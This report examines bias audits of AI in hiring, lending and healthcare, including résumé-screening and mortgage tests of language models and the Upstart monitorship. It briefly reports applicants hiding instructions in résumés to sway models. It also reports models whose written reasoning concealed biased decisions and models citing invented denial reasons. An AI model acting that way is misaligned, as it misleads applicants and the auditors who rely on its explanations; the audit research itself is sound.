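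The researchers had pymetrics run the stored game results of 939 applicants through 495 models to see what would have happened if they had applied more widely. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so none was unsuitable for every job by the vendor's own standard. This makes it more worrying that some people were rejected everywhere they applied, although the researchers had no independent measure of anyone's ability.

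People don't usually apply for hundreds of jobs in every field and city. When the researchers limited the simulation to jobs that similar applicants had sought, people needed about 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with about 10 if the decisions had been independent. A human recruiter can still reject an applicant whom the tool recommends.

### Audits of language models that read résumés

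The impact ratio has the same weaknesses when used to audit a language model that reads résumés. Such a model may behave differently from a classifier that scores games, and the Stanford researchers don't claim that their other results apply to it. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), researchers calculated impact ratios from a model's ratings of job applicants. When they counted only a score of 5 as success, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants. When they also counted a score of 4, White applicants did better. The estimates based only on scores of 5 were imprecise, and the ratios could not show whether the model was biased or the groups of applicants really differed. Still, an employer who published only one of these ratios could mislead people.

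The city's audit doesn't measure whether a model detects the qualifications a job requires. Roy, Majumdar and Deb tested this in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026). They had GPT-5.6 write résumés for 14 jobs in India, in fields such as software, law and medicine, and then removed required qualifications or added preferred ones to make 210 versions. Fifteen domain experts checked the job descriptions and judged whether the altered résumés were weaker or stronger. Their average agreement was 81%, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be defensible.

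Researchers at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore tested four models with downloadable weights: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They asked for judgements in six formats, including a yes-or-no decision, a score out of 100 and a checklist of qualifications. When they removed three required qualifications and asked the models to complete the checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the removals but MiniMax-M3 only 26%.

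A yes-or-no decision can hide differences that appear in a model's scores. MiniMax-M3 gave a software engineer's résumé an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed the three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when they instead added three preferred ones to the original. But when they asked for a yes-or-no decision, the model shortlisted every version every time. If it did this for all groups, the impact ratio would be 1.0, even though a qualified applicant would have no advantage over one who lacked half the skills in the advertisement.

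The order of the résumés also affected the results. All four models chose the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when that person came first. But in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the first applicant had the advantage, so an employer cannot assume that the bias always favors the same position. If résumés arrive in random order, the bias harms each racial group equally and the ratio does not show it.

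Roy and colleagues also put names on the résumés, comparing surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected castes and tribes with other surnames. They found no significant gap overall, as in Vohra and Ravikiran's name test, but some individual scores were far apart. GPT-OSS-120B scored the same IT résumé 85 under both Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy. After the researchers removed two qualifications, the score fell to 55 under Nadar, the surname from the protected group, and 78 under Duraisamy. In another case, Nemotron-3-Ultra scored the name from the protected group 23 points higher.

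The researchers picked these cases after seeing the results, and a few large differences are unsurprising among thousands of scores, so the cases are weak evidence of bias against any caste. They are better evidence that a model can treat individuals arbitrarily, since a gap of 23 points could easily decide who gets an interview. Averages hide such differences when they run in both directions.

Roy and colleagues used artificial résumés and did not examine any employer's own system or what recruiters do with the scores. But they cite an experiment in which a language model's biased recommendations changed the decisions of the people reviewing them. If this is common, employers who avoid an audit by pointing to human involvement may be relying on reviewers whom the tool has influenced. The team also found that applicants could often sway the models by hiding instructions in a résumé, which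 puts honest applicants at a disadvantage unless the employer guards against it.

### What disabled applicants could add

The experts in this audit knew the jobs, but job seekers and disabled people did not help design it. They might have suggested other details to vary, such as an employment gap or a school's name.

Games and video interviews can also prevent disabled applicants from showing skills they have. The traits that pymetrics measured included processing speed. A person with a hand tremor might think quickly but respond slowly, and an auditor who saw only the final score could not tell that this had happened. Someone with a tremor would probably notice the problem within minutes of starting the game.

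Adding disability to the list of required impact ratios would be of limited help, because many applicants don't disclose a disability and those who do have very different needs. A single ratio for disabled applicants would combine a deaf person, who might do well in a silent game, with a blind person who could not play it at all. This is the same problem as in the warehouse and finance example, but splitting the ratio by disability would often leave groups too small for statistics. Asking disabled people to try the tool before an employer buys it would be a more direct test.

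### The law beyond New York City

Other jurisdictions rely less on required audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or to use postcodes as a stand-in for one. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for decisions such as hiring. As of June, however, the state had postponed its detailed rules, according to Washington Legal Foundation. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to disclose their tools but not to have them audited for bias. Courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing in a discrimination case, which gives employers a reason to test more thoroughly than New York City requires.

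New York State has amended its human rights law to expressly recognise disparate impact claims in employment (Paul, Weiss, *New York State and City Employment Law Update*, 2026). State laws like this matter more now that the federal government is retreating from disparate impact. The European Union's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk. Bommasani and colleagues expected its requirements for such systems to apply from August 2026, but the fundamental rights assessments described earlier do not become compulsory until December 2027.

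Courts are also considering whether vendors share responsibility. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb says in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) that courts are allowing claims against vendors to proceed, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case against a supplier of hiring software, but that the employer remains responsible for the outcome. A vendor's pooled audit would be a poor defence for an employer whose own finance jobs had a ratio of 0.5. DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that a vendor's audit even satisfies Local Law 144.

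## How much access does an auditor need? Evidence from lending

When a model turns down more Black applicants than white ones, an auditor needs to know whether a fairer model would have worked just as well, which the decisions alone can't show. Two lending audits show how much access matters. In the first, a lender let outsiders test its credit model and build alternatives to it. In the second, researchers gave real mortgage applications to language models without any lender's cooperation.

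### How outsiders got inside Upstart's model

Upstart's online platform decides who can get a consumer loan from its partner banks and at what interest rate. Its machine-learning model, which is not a language model, predicts whether each borrower will default or repay early. The model uses ordinary credit records and less common information, including the applicant's education.

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges paid more for loans than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this. Several senators wrote to the company, and the group began talks with it alongside the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. That December the three agreed that Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, would test Upstart's lending model as a neutral monitor. The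 firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of its four public reports, recounts this history. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* The monitor and Upstart still ended in open disagreement, although the payment could have made the monitor reluctant to criticise.

Before the tests began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and grouped them by graduates' income instead. It also adjusted the income figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial minority, so that their graduates' average income equalled that of graduates from other colleges. The monitor tested only the revised model, so nobody outside the company knows how much these changes helped.

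### Approval gaps

Lenders usually don't know the race of people who apply for consumer loans, so the monitor had to estimate it. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes the method, which combines an applicant's surname and address. If these suggest a 50% chance that someone is Black and a 50% chance that they are white, the person counts as half an applicant in each group. In its analysis, the monitor also set the same loan amount and term for every applicant, and left out people whom every partner bank would have rejected regardless of the model's prediction.

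The monitor then calculated approval ratios like the impact ratios used in hiring, but treated a ratio below 0.90 as serious if the gap was also statistically significant. This threshold is stricter than the four-fifths rule. The monitor argued that a lender can adjust an automated model and measure the result much more easily than an employer can redesign a hiring process.

A threshold also keeps auditors from rejecting a better model over a trivial decline. Suppose an alternative raised the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowered the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. An auditor who allowed no group's ratio to fall would have to reject it.

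In early 2021 the approval-rate ratio for Black applicants was below the 0.90 threshold, and it was still below it a year later. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio was above the threshold. Hispanic, Asian and older applicants did better than the groups they were compared with. Gaps in interest rates were too small to count as serious. The public reports withhold the exact ratios as commercially sensitive.

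The monitor chose not to adjust these figures for credit scores or other measures of risk. A score may predict default and still create a larger gap than an equally good predictor would, and adjusting for the score would hide that. The unadjusted gap doesn't show that Upstart broke the law, and the monitor said it often finds such gaps in credit models. Under the monitor's method, the gap was a reason to look for an alternative.

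### Proxies for race

A model that isn't given an applicant's race can still use a close proxy for it. US lawyers have commonly treated using such a proxy as intentional discrimination, even if the model produces no overall gap between racial groups.

To look for proxies, the monitor tried to predict applicants' estimated race from the information Upstart used, and scored the predictions from 0 to 1. Guessing from each group's share of borrowers scored 0.434, and two models that used all of Upstart's variables scored only 0.495 and 0.480. No single variable stood out as a predictor of race. Some variables predicted whether a borrower was 62 or over, which is unsurprising because older people tend to have longer credit histories. But the monitor found no evidence that these variables were useful mainly because they revealed age.

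This is reassuring about the individual variables, but less so about Upstart's model as a whole. The model combines variables as it learns, and a combination could be a proxy for race even if no single variable in it was. The monitor could not test for that. The monitor's racial labels were also estimates, and errors in them could make a real proxy look weaker. So even an auditor with inside access could say only that it had found no close proxies.

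### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

Under the disparate impact test the monitor applied, a legitimate business need does not excuse a gap if a less discriminatory alternative would reasonably meet the same need.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes the search. The monitor's software tried many combinations of Upstart's variables, adjusted the model's settings and retrained it each time. It ruled out alternatives that created a serious new gap for another group or significantly worsened an existing one. The remaining question was how much accuracy an alternative could lose.

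Upstart judges its models by an error score, whose details are confidential. The monitor estimated that the current model's average score had a standard error of 10 points. In other words, if Upstart tested the same model on new but similar loans, there would be about a 68% chance that the average would land within 10 points of the first result. The monitor proposed to accept any alternative whose average was inside that range. It concentrated on two:

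| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Within the 10-point range? | Yes | No |
| Approval ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants | Higher | Higher still, with every group at 0.90 or above |
| Loans that applicants would accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The monitor thought a court would probably consider Model 2 good enough. It predicted defaults as well as the current model, so there was little reason to fear that it would lend to people who couldn't repay. Model 4 missed more of the borrowers who would default, although it wrongly rejected fewer people who would repay.

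The profit estimates assume that the current model's predictions are exactly right, which is unlikely. They also leave out people Upstart turned down who would have repaid. Even an auditor with inside access can't tell how many there are, because Upstart has repayment records only for people who got loans.

### How much accuracy may an alternative lose?

The monitor argued that Upstart already accepts some uncertainty whenever it deploys a model, so the company can't reasonably reject an alternative that performs within the same range. To support this, the monitor tested an alternative model on older loans. The model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the training period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The test was imperfect because the monitor had used later data when choosing which variables to drop and had to use a simpler model than Upstart's.

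Upstart replied that the two models should be compared with each other on the same loans. The two sides could therefore disagree about the same results. Suppose, for example, that the current model has error scores of 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 on five batches of loans, and an alternative is five points worse on every batch. The current model's average is 500, with a standard error of about 7. The alternative's average is 505, which is within one standard error, so it passes the monitor's test. But it did worse on every batch, so by Upstart's method it is clearly less accurate.

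Upstart's method is better at showing whether an alternative is less accurate. The monitor was asking whether the loss is large enough to matter, which is closer to the legal question. But the monitor's range is an odd measure of what matters to a lender. With 15 batches instead of five, the range would shrink to about 5 points, so a lender that tested its model more thoroughly would not have to accept as large a loss. Model 2 would only just have passed. Some lenders avoid the problem by setting the largest loss they will accept in advance, for example 5% on their usual measure.

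Upstart also said its business depends on accuracy more than a bank's does, because banks and investors fund its loans. Nat Hoopes, its head of public policy, told American Banker that regulators had not indicated that they were comfortable with less accurate predictions of default. Stephen Hayes of Relman Colfax answered that a lender is probably fooling itself if it thinks a difference of half a percentage point in testing will decide whether it makes a profit.

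Developers tune a model to do as well as possible on their chosen measure, so most alternatives will do at least slightly worse on it. A lender whose standard is to reject alternatives for any measurable loss will hardly ever adopt one. The monitor warned that even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing".

Upstart updated its model before the search finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2. The monitor also hadn't checked whether Model 2 predicted risk less accurately for some groups than for others. It recommended that Upstart use the same method for future models. Upstart adopted nearly everything else the monitor suggested, including the 0.90 threshold, but not the standard for accepting an alternative. The company said it had developed a better way to search for alternatives, but the monitor did not verify this.

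### Real mortgage applications, given to language models

An outside auditor can't repeat most of that work but can still learn a lot from a model's answers. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested four small language models with downloadable weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-Open-Finance-8B, which its developers had adapted for finance. The team did not test any lender's system.

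The researchers started with federal records of mortgage applications that lenders had denied in 2023, in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. Each application came from a neighbourhood with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. For each one, they found a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar average income. They gave the models two versions of each application, with the same applicant income, debts and loan. The versions differed only in the neighbourhood's income relative to the metropolitan area and the percentage of its residents who belonged to a minority.

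This produced 8,373 counterfactual pairs. The models had to approve or deny each version and, for a denial, choose from nine standard reasons. The researchers compared the denial rates for three groups in each of the five states, which made 15 comparisons per model.

Llama-3.1-8B denied the minority-area version significantly more often in all 15 comparisons. The gap was widest for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, at 20.6 percentage points, with denial rates of about 55% and 34%. The finance model had significant gaps in 13 comparisons and Qwen in 11. Mistral had two significant gaps, both small.

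### Denial reasons and anti-bias instructions

An auditor who counted only Mistral's decisions would think it fair and miss a difference in the reasons it gave for denials. When it denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-area version. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons, compared with 2.56 for the White-area version. It cited "Other" in 51.3% of the minority-area denials and 7.7% of the White-area denials.

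Rejected applicants use a lender's reasons to decide what to fix before they apply again. US lending rules require a lender to state its main reasons specifically. An applicant who is told that her debts are too high can pay some off or show that the figure is wrong, but she can't work out what to change or dispute if the reason given is "Other".

Some reasons had no basis in the application. The finance model cited credit history more often for minority areas in seven of the 15 comparisons, although it had received no credit history for anyone. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral, the property that secures the loan, more often for minority areas, even though the loan was the same share of the property's value in both versions. The models' reasons also matched the lenders' real ones poorly, so the models weren't simply copying the lenders. For three models, the match was usually slightly worse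 for the minority-area version.

The researchers also tried adding three instructions to the prompt. One told the model to obey lending law and not to discriminate, one told it to ignore the neighbourhood's population, and one told it to act as a fair-lending examiner. The table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points:

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
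|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Don't discriminate | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as an examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

None of the instructions reduced the gap in every model. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood worked best, but the model then began to cite credit history more often for minority areas in 10 of the 15 comparisons. An auditor who had checked only Llama's decisions would have reported a partial success. After the instruction not to discriminate, Qwen gave minority-area applicants fewer specific reasons and more often gave the reason as "Other".

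### What the mortgage test leaves uncertain

The study used only applications that lenders had denied, so its results don't cover approved applicants, whose finances might be strong enough that the neighbourhood made no difference. The results also can't show which of a model's two answers was right. If the model approved the White version, its decision differed from the real lender's, but the lender may have known about a bad credit record that the model wasn't given.

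The researchers also matched the neighbourhoods' incomes only to within 10%, and the model could see both figures. If the White neighbourhoods tended to be slightly richer, income could account for part of the gap. It seems unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points, but the study can't separate the effect of income from that of the minority percentage because both changed together. A third version of each application, with only the minority percentage changed, would have separated them.

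Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the missing information may have inflated the gaps. With no credit score, savings or employment history to consider, a model may give more weight to the neighbourhood. The researchers also used a prompt format that most of the models had not been trained on, which could have affected how closely the models followed the anti-bias instructions.

### Why did names produce no gap?

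Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant racial gap when they changed the names on credit files. This could be because they tested newer and mostly much larger models. It could also be because they relied on names, which a model may not connect with race, whereas the mortgage test stated the minority percentage outright. The mortgage study calls this percentage a proxy because it doesn't give the applicant's own race, but it is a much plainer signal than a surname.

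The size of the models is probably not the whole explanation. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Donald Bowen and others that found racial disparities in GPT-4 Turbo, a much larger model, using 6,000 experimental mortgage applications that stated each applicant's race and credit score. GPT-4 Turbo is now old, and newer models may behave differently. The obvious next test would give recent models each application twice, once with a name and once with a neighbourhood, and include a credit score both times.

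For a lender, a name test alone is therefore not enough, because an application always includes an address as well.

### What each level of access can establish

The two audits suggest three levels of access, though an auditor may have something in between:

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | Whether changing one detail changes a decision or its reasons | How large the gap is among real applicants |
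| Records of real decisions | How approval rates differ between groups, products or places | What caused the gap, and whether the lender could have avoided it |
| The model, its data and repayment records | Whether single variables stand in for race, and what an alternative would cost | Whether combinations of variables stand in for race, and whether rejected applicants would have repaid |

Mortgages are unusual because federal law makes many decision records public. Those records show that in 2023 lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for ordinary home-purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants. There is no equivalent public database for personal loans like Upstart's, and the monitor and both sides in the monitorship recommended creating one.

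An auditor can show that a language model is unsuitable for a task from its outputs alone. If a model invents a credit problem for applicants from minority areas, a lender doesn't need repayment records to know that the reason shouldn't be sent out. A fair-housing group could test a lender's public chatbot in the same way, by posing as two borrowers from different neighbourhoods, asking the same mortgage question and comparing the advice.

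But an auditor can't tell from outputs alone whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. In the mortgage test, Mistral's decisions were much more even than Llama's, but nobody knows which model would be better at picking borrowers who repay. A lender could fairly object to an even-handed model that picked them badly. The simplest alternative is to delete the two lines about the neighbourhood, and nobody knows how that would affect the model's accuracy either. A lender could test the change on its past loans, which an outsider can't do.

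Deeper access requires more secrecy. The monitor knew Upstart's exact approval ratios but could not publish them, while the mortgage team published all its prompts and the denial rates it measured for every model, state and group before adding the anti-bias instructions. Protecting Upstart's data also made the monitor's tests much slower and more laborious than a company's internal tests would be. The monitor suggested that governments set up secure facilities where selected researchers could study confidential lending data.

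The company also has to agree to give the auditor access. Upstart agreed after an advocacy group published a study done from outside the company. Even an inconclusive outside test can be useful if it leads to a better one. The monitor took no position on the study's findings and noted that its own methods and access were different.

### Lending law in late 2026

Much of the pressure on US lenders to look for alternatives came from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Act, said that the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises the change, which took effect on 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the agency received about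 64,500 comments and said that most opposed the rule.

The CFPB had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact when supervising lenders and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

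The change affects some audit tests more than others. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, so a lender still has good reason to check for proxies for race. But the search for a less discriminatory alternative has lost most of its federal backing for personal loans. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under it in 2015. The CFPB's rule concerns a different law and can't overturn that decision.

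The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The ban now focuses on statements that show an intention to discriminate, and no longer covers those that merely create a negative impression. If a lender's chatbot were less encouraging to borrowers from minority neighbourhoods, an auditor could still measure the difference, but a borrower might have more trouble challenging it under this rule.

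Courts have not yet settled whether the CFPB has read the Act correctly, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls the outcome unclear. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn the changes, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

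Some states have said they will keep enforcing the older standard. In September, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, including California, New York and Illinois, issued their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They wrote that federal agencies cannot rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that state and federal law still prohibit unjustified disparate impacts. The guidance creates no new rights, but they warned lenders in their states that a change in federal policy won't protect them from state action.

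New Jersey, which did not sign the guidance, has had its own disparate impact rules since late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike them down, arguing that they push lenders into race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

That argument could also threaten searches like the one at Upstart. The monitor used estimates of race to compare models, and preferred one partly because it approved more Black applicants. The defence would be that the chosen model does not use an applicant's race as an input and applies the same rules to everyone. If a court rejected that defence, a lender could still measure a racial gap in approvals but might break the law by choosing a model to reduce it.

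## Do audit findings lead to less biased systems?

Audit findings sometimes lead to less biased systems, but the best-documented improvements are in face analysis and a hospital prediction model, not in language models. Findings make a system fairer only if someone changes the system in response and the change works. Many published audits of language models stop before that point.

### From a finding to a permanent test

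In the palliative care audit, GPT-4o raised fears of addiction for a dying Hispanic patient but not for a White one. Suppose a hospital uses a similar model to advise its doctors, and one of them reports the same fault.

A hospital first has to reproduce a reported fault. Staff need the exact wording of the request and the model's version and settings, and they need to send the request several times. Balazadeh and colleagues found that a fault may not reappear on every attempt, so one good answer doesn't disprove a report.

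The next task is to estimate how common the fault is. The hospital could take its own past cases, change only the patient's ethnicity and count the answers that mention addiction. If the model mentioned addiction for 5% of White patients and 15% of Hispanic patients, about 140 cases per group would usually be enough to detect the gap, according to the standard sample-size formula.

Staff then look for the cause. The model may have learned the association in training, but the hospital may also have told it to "consider the patient's culture", or given it a guideline that links ethnicity to drug misuse. Removing the instruction and the guideline one at a time and repeating the test would show which of them matters. If the instruction is responsible, the hospital can delete it without waiting for the developer.

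After making a change, the hospital needs to test it on new cases as well as the old ones, since a fix may work only on the cases that prompted it. The doctor who reported the fault should read some of the new answers, because a program that searches for the word "addiction" would pass a model that had switched to "misuse", or one that no longer warned anyone, including patients with a real history of addiction.

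Finally, the hospital should keep the case and run it again after every update, because newer models gave bad answers to some of the Stanford prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered well.

### Instructions, filters and retraining

The easiest change is to tell the model not to discriminate. In the mortgage test, none of these instructions narrowed the gap in every model. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suggest why employers may overestimate how well such instructions work. Karvonen is an independent researcher and Marks works at Anthropic, so the audit was external for every model except Anthropic's.

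Researchers asked models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether to interview candidates whose applications differed only in signs of race or gender. They tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles. With a simple hiring prompt, the models showed little bias. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between racial or gender groups, even with the anti-bias instructions still in the prompt.

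Whenever the models' decisions differed by race or gender, they favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias and justified the decisions in neutral terms. An employer therefore needs to test an anti-bias instruction inside the full prompt it will use, and to compare decisions across groups instead of relying on the models' explanations.

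A filter checks each answer before anyone sees it and blocks or rewrites the answer if it detects bias. Filters can miss bias, as when Perspective API missed veiled hate that IndieLabel's users noticed. A filter that checks one answer at a time also can't detect that a model rates one group's pain slightly lower on average, or that an answer leaves out a treatment.

A developer can also retrain a model on answers that experts have rewritten, or on their ratings of its answers. This could correct faults that nobody can describe in a short instruction, but it can also teach the model the experts' mistakes. Most of Google's raters missed the false claim about skin thickness, so training on their ratings could have reinforced it. The Google and Stanford teams both published questions that developers could use in retraining, but neither reported retraining and retesting a model.

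### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it reads a text. Researchers have found that a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, so shifting the activations along that direction makes them more typical of text about men or about women.

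To find the direction, the researchers gave the model artificial texts about people from two groups, such as men and women. They averaged the activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other and rescaled the result to get a direction, u. They then measured how far each group's average lay along u and took the midpoint, b. When the model reads a real application, the edit moves its activations, v, to that midpoint:

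v′ = v + (b − v·u)u

Here v·u is the application's position along the direction. If men average 3 and women average 1, the midpoint is 2, and the edit moves every application to 2 while leaving the rest of its information unchanged. Setting the position to zero would be simpler, but it damaged some models so badly that they could no longer give valid answers.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point in most tests and below 2.5 in all of them. It also worked when the researchers removed names and suggested race through a college, comparing the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse with Georgetown and Emory. After the edit, Gemma-2 and Mistral models lost less than 0.5% on a test of general knowledge, while Gemma-3 models lost between 1% and 3.7%.

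The researchers found the directions in artificial texts and tested them on real résumés, which makes it less likely that the edit works only on texts like those used to find the directions. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt that had this problem. In 2025 work, Nguyen and Tan cut racial bias by about half in two small models but found that the improvement carried over poorly to differently worded prompts.

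An employer that rents a closed model can't make this edit, because the edit requires access to the model's activations. It also covers only the groups for which somebody has found a direction in those activations. It would not help a disabled applicant, or a woman whom the model scores lower because of a gap in employment. In a clinic it could do harm, since correct advice sometimes depends on the patient's sex. The researchers measured the edit's effect in an experiment, not in an employer's hiring.

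### Changing the target of a care-management algorithm

None of these methods would have fixed the US algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs. It did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports an external audit covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The researchers had no contact with the algorithm's developer until they had finished, but the hospital's records included the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for its care programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also cost about $1,800 a year less than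 White patients with the same number of conditions, so an algorithm that accurately predicted cost could still underestimate their needs.

The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5% in a simulation of fairer selection. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute the rise to a closer measure of need, but the simulation didn't use a model with a new target.

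To find out what a new target would do, the researchers trained three models on the same kind of data, without race, and compared the top 3% of patients that each one chose:

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs among those patients | Share of all active chronic conditions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
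| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions therefore nearly doubled the Black share, from 14.1% to 26.7%, a large improvement but much smaller than the quoted one. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding ill ones, so which model is more accurate depends on the programme's purpose. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money might still prefer the original model.

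The researchers then contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together they built a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This improvement was shown in a test, and in 2019 the researchers described putting the improvements into the product only as a goal.

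More than four years later, Obermeyer told a February 2024 hearing, published as the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, that it was unclear whether the company was selling the new version or the original. He also said he had seen no evidence that companies had withdrawn other algorithms of this kind. His written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024), stated more firmly that many of the biased algorithms his team studied were still in use. He did not report a survey of hospitals, so it is hard to tell how many.

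He asked Congress to make developers state exactly what their algorithms predict, so that none could sell a prediction of cost as a measure of need. He also wanted independent evaluators to check the predictions on new data, which they can do without seeing how an algorithm works. He has some stake in the proposal because he co-founded a company that offers such evaluations for free, but the proposal would have exposed this fault.

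### Human review and withdrawal

Many organisations respond to a biased system by having a person check its decisions, but this can achieve little. Doctors using the care-management algorithm saw its scores along with information from patients' records and decided whom to enrol. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made it 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of score would have made it 26.9%.

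Reviewers may also have almost no time. Michelle Mello, a witness at the Senate Finance Committee hearing, described an insurer that used an algorithm, though not AI, to refuse claims. Human reviewers spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal. To find out whether human review works, auditors should measure how long reviewers take, how often they overrule the system and whether their changes reduce the gap.

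If no change fixes the bias, the organisation can stop using the system. In a 2019 letter, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the care-management algorithm, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or to stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Withdrawing a system ends the harm it does directly, but something has to replace it. An employer that drops a biased résumé screener may go back to recruiters who prefer applicants named Emily to applicants named Lakisha, so the replacement needs an audit as well.

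### What happens to reports inside companies

An outside auditor usually depends on someone inside the company to act on a finding. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies for *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*. All 12 had tried to involve users in looking for bias, mostly in products such as search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots.

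The practitioners had turned to users because their own tests missed too much. One team used fictional profiles to imagine how Black artists might see its recommendations, then realised it was still relying on its own assumptions. Another practitioner brought in native speakers because nobody on the development team knew the language they were testing.

Users' reports also helped practitioners win arguments with colleagues. Five of the 12 gave this as a major reason for involving users, and three were working on fairness even though it wasn't part of their job. One said that users' bad experiences "work way better than numbers" in persuading business owners to take a problem seriously. An audit report may therefore have more effect if it includes an account from someone the system harmed as well as an impact ratio.

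The practitioners found it difficult to recruit people with the relevant identities and experience. They wanted to guide participants towards useful tests, but worried that too much guidance would make participants repeat the team's blind spots. Turning the reports into a decision was also hard, because a majority vote can hide bias that a minority has noticed. One practitioner said that when a user flagged a stereotyped recommendation, the team needed to know why the user objected before it could think of a fix.

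Practitioners also described obstacles unrelated to the quality of the findings: fears of bad publicity, legal and privacy concerns, and pressure for profit that worked against protecting small groups. These practitioners had chosen to involve users and agreed to talk about it, so companies in general are probably less receptive. Deng and colleagues studied how practitioners work, not whether the products became less biased.

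### AI agents that help auditors

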